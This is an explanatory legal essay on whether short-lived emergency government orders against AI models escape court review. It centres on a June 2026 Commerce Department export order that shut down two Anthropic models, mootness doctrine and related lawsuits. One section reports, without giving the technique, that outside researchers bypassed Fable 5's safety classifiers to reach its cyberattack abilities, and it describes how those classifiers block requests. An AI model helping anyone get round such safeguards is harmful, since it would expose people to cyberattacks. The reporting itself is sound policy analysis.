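# Why emergency government actions against AI models may escape judicial review

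## How courts review a government order, and why time matters

Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether a government action is lawful. In the United States, a company that objects to a federal order can ask a federal judge to suspend the order, cancel it or declare it illegal. The judge can act only if someone sues, and only while a ruling would still make a practical difference to that person. Both conditions make it harder for courts to review an emergency order, which is a binding government instruction that takes effect immediately, without a prior hearing or public comment. An agency can issue one in an afternoon and withdraw it a few weeks later, before a judge rules on it.

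The US government has begun to use such orders against AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If such orders regularly end before a court can rule, nobody finds out whether they were legal, but officials and companies may still treat them as a guide to what can happen next. An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government, over a ban on federal purchases, did reach a final judgment, which makes it a natural comparison.

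### Three kinds of government action

Officials can act against an AI model by issuing a binding order, refusing to buy it, or making an informal request, and their choice affects how easily a court can review the action.

A binding order, such as the June order, legally requires a company to do something or to stop. Commerce did not publish the June order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind US controls on civilian technology with military uses. Under ECRA, Commerce can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a given export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June order was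 far broader, covering every foreign national, even those living in the United States. Export law allows this because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Secrecy makes it harder for anyone other than the recipient to sue, because outsiders do not know which power the agency used or what danger it had in mind.

When the government bans its own agencies from buying a product, it acts as a customer, and everyone else can still use the product. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Agencies have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, and government lawyers argued that these agencies had merely done "internal IT housekeeping".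 The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument for eight civilian agencies in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs most challenges to agencies, a court generally reviews only final agency action, a step that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. Cutting Anthropic off met that test because the company lost each agency as a client and any prospect of future business with it. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken only interim steps. Judge Rita Lin ruled for them on the APA claim, but held that they too had violated the Constitution. An agency that pauses its use of a model without announcing anything further is therefore harder to sue under the APA than one that cancels.

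A purchasing decision can be hard to distinguish from a binding order. On the same day as the President's directive, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work. Judge Lin treated this as a boycott that Hegseth had no legal authority to order.

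An informal request has no legal force, though there may be a threat behind it. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused and could challenge the measures that followed in court, but a company that gives in has no order to challenge. Courts can deal with threats in some cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech the officials dislike. But the plaintiff has to prove the coercion, and a company that wants good relations with its regulator has little reason to try.

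### Who may sue, and what a court can order

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could repair. A company that receives an order has standing, and its customers may have it too. Anthropic stayed out of the lawsuit over the June order and thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that uses Anthropic's models in its drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, whom the order covered. Legion also relied on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A customer is in a weaker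 position than the company that received the order, because the customer knows less about the government's reasons and the company can settle with officials without consulting it.

A court can grant a winning plaintiff four forms of relief. A declaration is a judge's formal statement that the action was illegal. Vacatur sets the action aside. An injunction is an order to officials to do something or stop doing it, and officials who disobey can be held in contempt of court. Money compensates the plaintiff for its loss.

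Anthropic won the first three remedies in August 2026, over the government's objections. The government had asked Judge Lin to send the supply chain designation back to the department but leave it in force meanwhile, which courts sometimes do when the errors are procedural or cancellation would be very disruptive. She refused, holding that the errors were serious and that the government had shown no harm after five months under a temporary injunction. She added a permanent injunction because vacatur would cancel the designation but leave the President's directive in place, and agencies could start carrying it out again.

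The scope of each remedy also matters when the plaintiff is a single customer. Farrier (2026), in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, counts roughly 600 legal challenges to presidential actions taken in 2025 and describes how, while those cases were under way, the Supreme Court took away lower courts' power to issue nationwide injunctions. Legion asked for both an injunction, which might have protected only Legion, and vacatur, which would have cancelled the order for every customer.

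Money is the hardest remedy to get. The APA allows only claims for relief other than money damages, so a company that wants compensation from the federal government has to find a narrower statute. Anthropic estimated that the February measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they came back into force. This gap is serious when an order has already ended, because a judge can no longer suspend or cancel it, and only money could make up for the business a company lost while it was in force.

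### How long each stage takes

A lawsuit begins with a complaint. A plaintiff who needs a fast ruling also asks for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days or even hours, in extreme cases before the other side has replied. The order normally expires after 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. The next step is a preliminary injunction, which suspends the government's action while the lawsuit continues. The judge hears both sides and considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, and whether a pause is fair to the other side and the public.

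These early steps can go quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic filed its complaint and requested a restraining order on 9 March. Judge Lin held a conference the next day and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* bound the agencies only "pending final resolution of this action", and Judge Lin delayed its effect for a week so that the government could appeal.

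Final judgment came on 27 August, after 171 days. That is fast, partly because there was no trial. Judges decide challenges to an agency mostly on the agency's own written record, so they can usually rule by summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts.

The median times in the table come from three U.S. Courts publications. The trial-court figures are from *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) and the appeal figures are from *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026), both for the year to 30 June 2026. The exception is the national appeal figure, which is from *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) and covers the year to 31 March. Washington has its own column because many plaintiffs sue federal agencies there, as Legion did.

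| Stage | All federal courts | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the end of a civil case, however it ends | 6.9 months | 7.1 months |
| Complaint to civil trial | 33.7 months | 66.4 months |
| Notice of appeal to decision | 9.9 months | 10.9 months |

The 6.9-month median is a poor guide to how long a contested suit against the government takes. It includes cases that the parties settled or dropped, as well as prisoners' petitions, which made up almost 30% of the civil cases filed that year. It is also unstable, having been 22.5 months a year earlier. The U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* gives a more informative breakdown for the year to September 2025. Cases that ended without any action by the court took a median of 5.1 months, while the 1,462 cases (out of 355,243) that went to trial took a median of 30.7 months. Even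 in the two fastest trial courts of 2025, the medians to civil trial were 16.4 and 17.9 months, according to *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026). Suits against agencies seldom need a trial, so it seems reasonable to expect a first final judgment in about six to 18 months.

An appeal then adds most of a year. Among the regional appeals courts, the median time ranges from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit to 15.9 months in the Second. Cases usually end there. The Supreme Court issued final decisions in only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026).

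But higher courts can suspend a lower court's ruling in days or weeks, so a plaintiff can lose an early victory about as fast as it won it. By Farrier's count, the administration sent the Supreme Court 32 emergency applications in 2025, and by late December the Court had sided with it at least partly in 23. Lower-court rulings were also suspended in the litigation over President Trump's tariffs, the first of which he imposed in early February 2025. A trade court and then, on 29 August, an appeals court ruled against him, but the appeals court suspended both rulings while the government appealed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency statute he had used did not authorise tariffs, and he announced new ones under a different statute the same day.

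The June order lasted only eighteen days. If a judge had handled Legion's complaint as quickly as the March injunction, the ruling would have come around 10 July, ten days after Commerce lifted the order. If somebody had sued on 12 June itself, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the order was lifted. Only a temporary restraining order could comfortably have come in time. A judge who grants a restraining order or a preliminary injunction has not decided whether the government acted lawfully, and a preliminary injunction is a prediction about who will win. Judge Lin's prediction proved right in her own court, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected Anthropic's parallel challenge and upheld a supply chain designation as reasonable.

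### The argument in five premises

The argument that emergency orders against AI models escape judicial review can be set out as follows.

1. Emergency orders end quickly, before a court can give a final ruling. The June order fits. The February measures do not: the government kept defending them, and Judge Lin ruled on every claim within six months. What matters is whether officials withdraw the measure, and two episodes are too few to say how often they will.

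2. Once an order has ended, the lawsuit usually ends too, under the rule of mootness: a federal court must dismiss a case when a ruling could no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief. Sometimes an earlier ruling disappears as well. When a suit by the company U.S. Ordnance against the State Department became moot on appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) also vacated the trial court's opinion.

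3. The exceptions to mootness are uncertain. Under one of them, voluntary cessation, a defendant does not end a case merely by stopping the challenged conduct. Judge Lin relied on it in August 2026, since the government still defended its measures and would not agree to an injunction. The D.C. Circuit refused to apply it in the U.S. Ordnance case, because it saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its actions. Another exception covers disputes too short for a court to decide in time and likely to recur for the same plaintiff.

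4. Other legal routes are narrow. Money damages are mostly unavailable, an informal request may leave nothing to challenge, and Congress has exempted decisions under ECRA from the APA's ordinary provisions for judicial review.

5. The order still shapes later conduct. Officials and companies treat it as a guide to what is permitted, although no court has judged it: a precedent by conduct. There is some evidence of the fear this would require. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members worried about facing measures like Anthropic's without prior "findings or process". But they were writing about measures then before a court, and an order that officials withdrew after 18 days might leave a fainter impression, or a stronger one.

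The first four premises concern whether a court will rule, and the fifth concerns whether it matters if no court does. They also call for different remedies. Faster courts would weaken the first premise, and courts willing to rule on expired orders would weaken the second. A sunset clause, which ends an order on a fixed date unless officials renew it, limits the damage an unlawful order can do but gives courts less time to rule.

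## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

### Release, bypass and shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was open to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the answer when a request seems to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic expected people to find ways round the classifiers, so it set them to block many harmless requests too. That way, a small breach would probably expose nothing dangerous.

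US government testers had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. On 2 June, President Trump had also signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to show powerful new models to the government before release. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the arrangement's first test case, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

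Within three days of the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously.

On Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. This request was informal. The binding order came later, in a letter from the Commerce Department that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

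The letter barred Anthropic, effective immediately, from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating the two, The Next Web reported.

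### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides accept that Mythos 5 would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. They disagree about whether the bypass gave Fable 5's users those abilities, and about how Anthropic reacted when officials raised the problem.

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. Three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarised a similar account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable. The administration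 asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official called the company's response reckless. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* also reports an older worry that entities with links to China had gained access to Mythos. If all this is right, the haste is easy to defend. Anyone could use Fable 5, other people might find the same bypass, and every day of discussion gave them more time to find it.

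Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

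After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more detailed results on 30 June. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the 12 June statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even its small Haiku 4.5.

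These comparisons are the most specific public evidence on either side, though they come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them. They show that other models could have produced what was in Amazon's report, but not whether someone could have pushed the same technique further, which is closer to what the officials alleged. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

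The two accounts of the phone calls may conflict less than they appear to. A company given 90 minutes to withdraw a product may believe it is cooperating when it asks for evidence first, while officials who think the product is an uncontrolled weapon may take the request as a refusal.

### The letter and its two legal bases

Commerce normally restricts exports of a technology by publishing a rule that lists it, often after inviting comments. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can skip both steps by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The company can then apply for a licence or stop exporting, and it risks penalties if it does neither. Earlier letters typically concerned sales to particular customers, and Just Security notes that they often preceded broader, public restrictions.

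The June letter formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, but for a service with so many users the difference hardly mattered on the first evening.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so outsiders could see what it relied on. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter used the regulations' broad definition of a foreign person, which covers foreign companies and individuals but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence too. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

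Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited two sources of authority. The first was a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier AI model fits that description well enough, but the procedure is in doubt. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip that process. Commerce could reply that "interim" controls exist for urgent cases. But if that is enough, the department can avoid the process whenever it declares an emergency.

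The second source was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

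The order is much broader than the regulation. A Canadian programmer or a British government tester has no obvious connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce's best reply is probably that the regulation covers the risk of diversion, in which an item sold to an innocent buyer ends up with someone else. Online accounts are easy to share, resell or open under a false identity, so a control limited to a few countries might have achieved little. That would justify a broad order for a few days while Anthropic improved its checks, but it is a less convincing reason to keep British officials out for weeks.

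The House members also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for restoring access, and they asked whether Commerce had held other developers' models to the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

Both legal bases depend on something being exported, and whether anything was exported would probably have been a central question in any lawsuit. Lutnick's letter covered sending or taking the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national, which is a deemed export when it happens inside the United States. But customers use Fable 5 by sending requests and receiving answers over the internet, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, stay on Anthropic's servers.

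The case against Commerce starts with the department's own past positions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 advisory opinions, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, as Mayer Brown notes. A 2016 BIS rule added that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

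Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Lawmakers would hardly need the bill if Commerce already had that power. The bill suggests this reading but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and the Senate had not passed this one.

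Commerce's strongest argument is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some software and equipment for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer containing the information needed to use such tools may therefore qualify, and Anthropic has plainly released it to the person who asked. Rozenshtein considers this reading arguable. It would also let Commerce distinguish the old cloud opinions, which dealt with customers who ran software remotely, not with a service that can write new technical instructions on request.

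This argument has two weaknesses. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or naming the controlled items they would contribute to. And most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce would have to show that only a complete ban could stop the dangerous answers. That depends on how well Anthropic's classifiers work, so the legal question depends on the factual dispute about the bypass.

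Commerce could also argue that access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering a program. Giving a foreign national a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export under the regulations, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By analogy, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release either. The analogy is good but not decisive, because the rules explicitly exclude object code and contain no such exception for AI models.

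Commerce has a much stronger case for the small group of people who handle the weights directly. Letting a foreign employee at Anthropic open the weights looks like an ordinary release of technology. Even in that case, the department would be doing something new. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

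A judge might therefore have split the order, upholding it for some of Anthropic's staff and striking it down for customers. In June, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay found it "novel and uncertain". Customers seem to have had the better argument under the rules at the time. Commerce could weaken that argument in future cases by writing a rule that covers remote access, and a court ruling would have shown whether a new rule was necessary.

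### The easing of 26 June and the withdrawal of 30 June

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick relaxed part of the order in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. The letter, quoted at length in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

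The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense because Commerce could approve Mythos 5's users by name but had no list of Fable 5's users to check. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. He announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" after BIS had evaluated the diversion risk the models now presented, Miller reported. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

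By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government can fairly claim that its order, or the pressure that came with it, produced a safety fix in under three weeks. Whether the fix justified the shutdown depends on which account of the risk is right.

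The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Reuters' account of the letter, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, relayed, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to do three things:

- detect and deal with security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
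- report malicious activity to the government.

He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list on the same day. It promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication. It would set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Anthropic presented these promises as partly a continuation of almost two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how many of them resulted from the order.

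The order concerned two existing models, but it ended in commitments that cover future ones. Commerce might have had trouble getting as much from a court, where it would first have had to defend the letter's legal basis. Agreeing was not purely a concession for Anthropic, which had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It repeated on 30 June that the rules should be law and apply equally to all leading developers. It objected to how the government had used the power to block deployments.

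The government also kept some influence after the formal controls ended. On 30 June, with the licence requirement gone, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. A partner still waiting for access then would have had no order to challenge.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech sued in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days into the shutdown (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It argued that the directive went beyond what ECRA and the APA allow. It also cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US financial sanctions, which forbids the President to use his powers under it to block the exchange of "informational materials". Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials. This argument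 was secondary because Lutnick had relied on a different statute, but if it had succeeded, the government would have found it harder to reissue the order under its sanctions powers.

Legion said it was losing ground to competitors every day and could not win it back afterwards, and it told the court it would ask for a preliminary injunction. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from treating another developer, such as OpenAI, the same way, Gizmodo reported.

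Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the suit. Legion's lawyers confirmed this in a notice of 31 July, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

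Legion dropped its lawsuit voluntarily, and no court ruled on whether the June order was lawful or declared the case moot. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can generally drop a lawsuit without the judge's permission until the defendant has answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer, so a suit against a short-lived order can end before the government has to defend the order in court.

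Legion's decision is easy to understand. It had Fable 5 back, and the APA offered no compensation for the time it had lost. To continue, Legion would have had to spend money persuading a judge that an exception to mootness applied, and the ruling might have helped other companies more than Legion. Anthropic, which had the stronger claim, had chosen to negotiate.

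## Mootness: what happens to a lawsuit when the order is withdrawn

If Legion had continued its suit into July, Commerce would almost certainly have asked the court to dismiss it as moot, and would have had a good argument that no ruling could still give Legion effective relief. Legion wanted the order suspended during the case and then vacated. But Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A judge would have had nothing left to suspend or vacate. A declaration would have described a restriction that no longer existed, and press reports of the complaint mention no claim for money.

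Legion's losses remained, but a lasting harm prevents mootness only if a court can remedy it. In April 2022, four New Jersey nurses sued over Governor Philip Murphy's orders that certain healthcare companies require COVID-19 boosters. A hospital had fired three of them for declining one, and the fourth had resigned. Murphy rescinded the orders in June 2023. In *Katie Sczesny v. Philip Murphy* (2025), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, acknowledged that the nurses had not got their jobs back and that three still had dismissals on their records. It held the case moot anyway, because a declaration against the governor would not compel the hospital to rehire anyone. Legion would have faced the same difficulty, since no ruling against Commerce could bring back a customer who had left.

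### Where the rule comes from

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts the power to decide "cases" and "controversies". Courts have long read those words as a limit, so federal jurisdiction extends only to actual, ongoing disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mootness*. A court decides a dispute by settling what one party owes another or must stop doing to it. Answering a legal question that affects neither party is only advice, which the Supreme Court declined to give as early as 1793, when President Washington's administration asked the justices about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. If a dispute ends during a lawsuit, the court loses its power to decide the case and must dismiss it, even if both sides would like an answer.

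Standing and ripeness, like mootness, come from the words "Cases" and "Controversies" in Article III. Standing concerns the plaintiff's injury at the time it sues, and ripeness concerns whether the dispute is developed enough for a court to judge. If Legion had sued on 11 June over rumours of an order, its claim would have been unripe. On 23 June it had a live dispute and a plausible claim to standing. By 1 July the pending suit had probably become moot, and a new suit asking for the same relief would have failed for lack of standing.

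The rule is less firm than its constitutional origin suggests. Hall (2009), in *The Partially Prudential Doctrine of Mootness*, notes that courts have treated mootness since at least 1964 as a constitutional limit, which means the parties cannot waive it and judges must raise it themselves. Yet courts routinely hear moot cases when they see strong practical reasons to do so. Chief Justice Rehnquist noticed the same tension in a concurring opinion in *Honig v. Doe* (1988), which Hall quotes. He observed that Article III requires a case or controversy and makes no exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". If judges can make exceptions for practical reasons, then at least part of the rule is their own creation, and Congress could relax that part by statute, which it could not do if the Constitution required it.

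### Orders that expired

The best-known recent example is the travel ban. In March 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13,780, which suspended entry from six mainly Muslim countries for 90 days and refugee admissions for 120. Two appeals courts ruled against it, and the Supreme Court agreed to review both decisions. On 24 September, before the Court had heard argument, the 90 days ran out. Trump signed a new order that restricted travel from five of the six countries and added Chad, North Korea and Venezuela, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*. The next day the justices took the cases off their October calendar and asked the parties whether there was anything left to decide. The government argued that the cases were moot.

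They did so in two short orders. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2017) for 10 October dealt with the entry suspension. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Hawaii* (2017) came two weeks later, after the refugee provision had also expired. Each order vacated the appeals court's judgment and directed that court to dismiss the challenge. The justices expressed "no view on the merits".

Liptak (2017), in *Supreme Court Dismisses Appeal of the March-Version of the Travel Ban*, described the second dismissal as mostly housekeeping, because challenges to the September order were already on their way to the Court. That description was fair, since the justices upheld the September order in June 2018. They could do so because most of its restrictions had no end date. If the President had issued another 90-day order instead, it too could have expired before the justices ruled on it.

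During the pandemic, judges heard challenges to dozens of orders that governors kept revising. In Pennsylvania, four counties, several politicians and a group of businesses challenged stay-at-home orders, business closures and limits on gatherings. They won in the trial court in September 2020, but by the time the Third Circuit ruled on the state's appeal, the orders had expired, voters had amended the state constitution to curb the governor's emergency powers, and the legislature had ended the emergency. In *County of Butler v. Governor of Pennsylvania* (2021), the court concluded that the case was moot because it could no longer grant any relief. Neither of the two main exceptions to mootness applied, because the plaintiffs conceded that the state had not dropped its orders in response to the lawsuit, and the court saw no reasonable expectation that the same people would face the same orders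 again.

Judge Kent Jordan agreed with the result but did not find the decision easy. The state still maintained that its health secretary could order people to stay home and businesses to close, so he thought the possibility of new orders was "not fanciful". The plaintiffs had won a ruling that the old orders were unconstitutional, but they could not get a final answer even though the state still claimed the power to issue similar orders.

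The same court went further in *Clark v. Governor of New Jersey* (2022), a case about orders that officials had rescinded. According to Justia's summary of the case (2022), New Jersey presumptively permitted gatherings of up to ten people in March 2020, with no exception for worship. Two Christian congregations met anyway, received citations and sued. Less than a week later, Governor Murphy raised the indoor limit to 50 people or a quarter of the room's capacity, whichever was smaller, and lifted all limits on outdoor religious gatherings. In November 2022 the Third Circuit called the restrictions "long defunct". It upheld the dismissal by two votes to one, and the majority found that the congregations had offered only speculation that the dispute was still live, as Religion Clause (2022) reported.

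These cases are strong precedent for an agency that withdraws an order, but they relied on a judgment that the emergency would not return in the same form. That judgment is harder to make about AI models, because developers release more capable ones every few months and Lutnick explicitly reserved the power to reimpose the June controls. The extent to which such a reservation prevents a case from becoming moot depends on the voluntary cessation exception.

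A plaintiff can also argue that an expired order left legal consequences. New Jersey landlords challenged an order that let tenants pay rent out of their security deposits. In 2022 the Third Circuit called that case moot too, partly because dismissing it would have no such "collateral consequences". The June order may have left some, since Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic could therefore argue that a ruling against the original order would weaken the threat of renewed controls. The government would reply that Anthropic had agreed to the commitments. A customer such as Legion, which had made no commitments, could not use this argument.

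Often nobody asks a judge to decide whether a case is moot. On 14 August 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi purported to appoint an "Emergency Police Commissioner" over Washington's police. The city sued, and she rescinded the order the same day. The President's temporary power over the police expired on 10 September, and the city then gave notice that it was dropping the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police* (2025). Ten months later, Legion also gave notice that it was dropping its suit. A count of cases that courts dismissed as moot would include neither suit, so it would understate how many short-lived orders go unreviewed.

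### Erasing the lower court's judgment

The Pennsylvania plaintiffs lost their chance of a final ruling, and the appeals court also vacated the judgment they had won, following a practice named after *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950).

The government accused Munsingwear, a clothing company, of charging more than wartime price controls allowed. It asked for an injunction and, separately, for damages. The trial court found the prices lawful and refused the injunction. While the government was appealing, officials lifted the price controls, and the appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot. When the government returned to its damages claim, the company replied that a court had already settled the question. The Supreme Court agreed. The government could no longer appeal the judgment, but was still bound by it because it had never asked the appeals court to vacate it.

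Since then the losing side has known to ask for vacatur, and appeals courts usually grant it, because it would be unfair for a party to bear the legal effects of a ruling that it tried to appeal and could not. Vacatur ends those effects between the parties. A vacated appeals court judgment also stops binding the lower courts in its region. The opinion stays in the law reports, and lawyers can still cite its reasoning, but no later judge has to follow it.

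In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when a losing party makes the case moot by its own choice, for instance by settling, courts normally should not vacate the judgment against it. The Court reasoned that precedents are valuable to the legal community, so the parties to one case should not be able to erase them by agreement.

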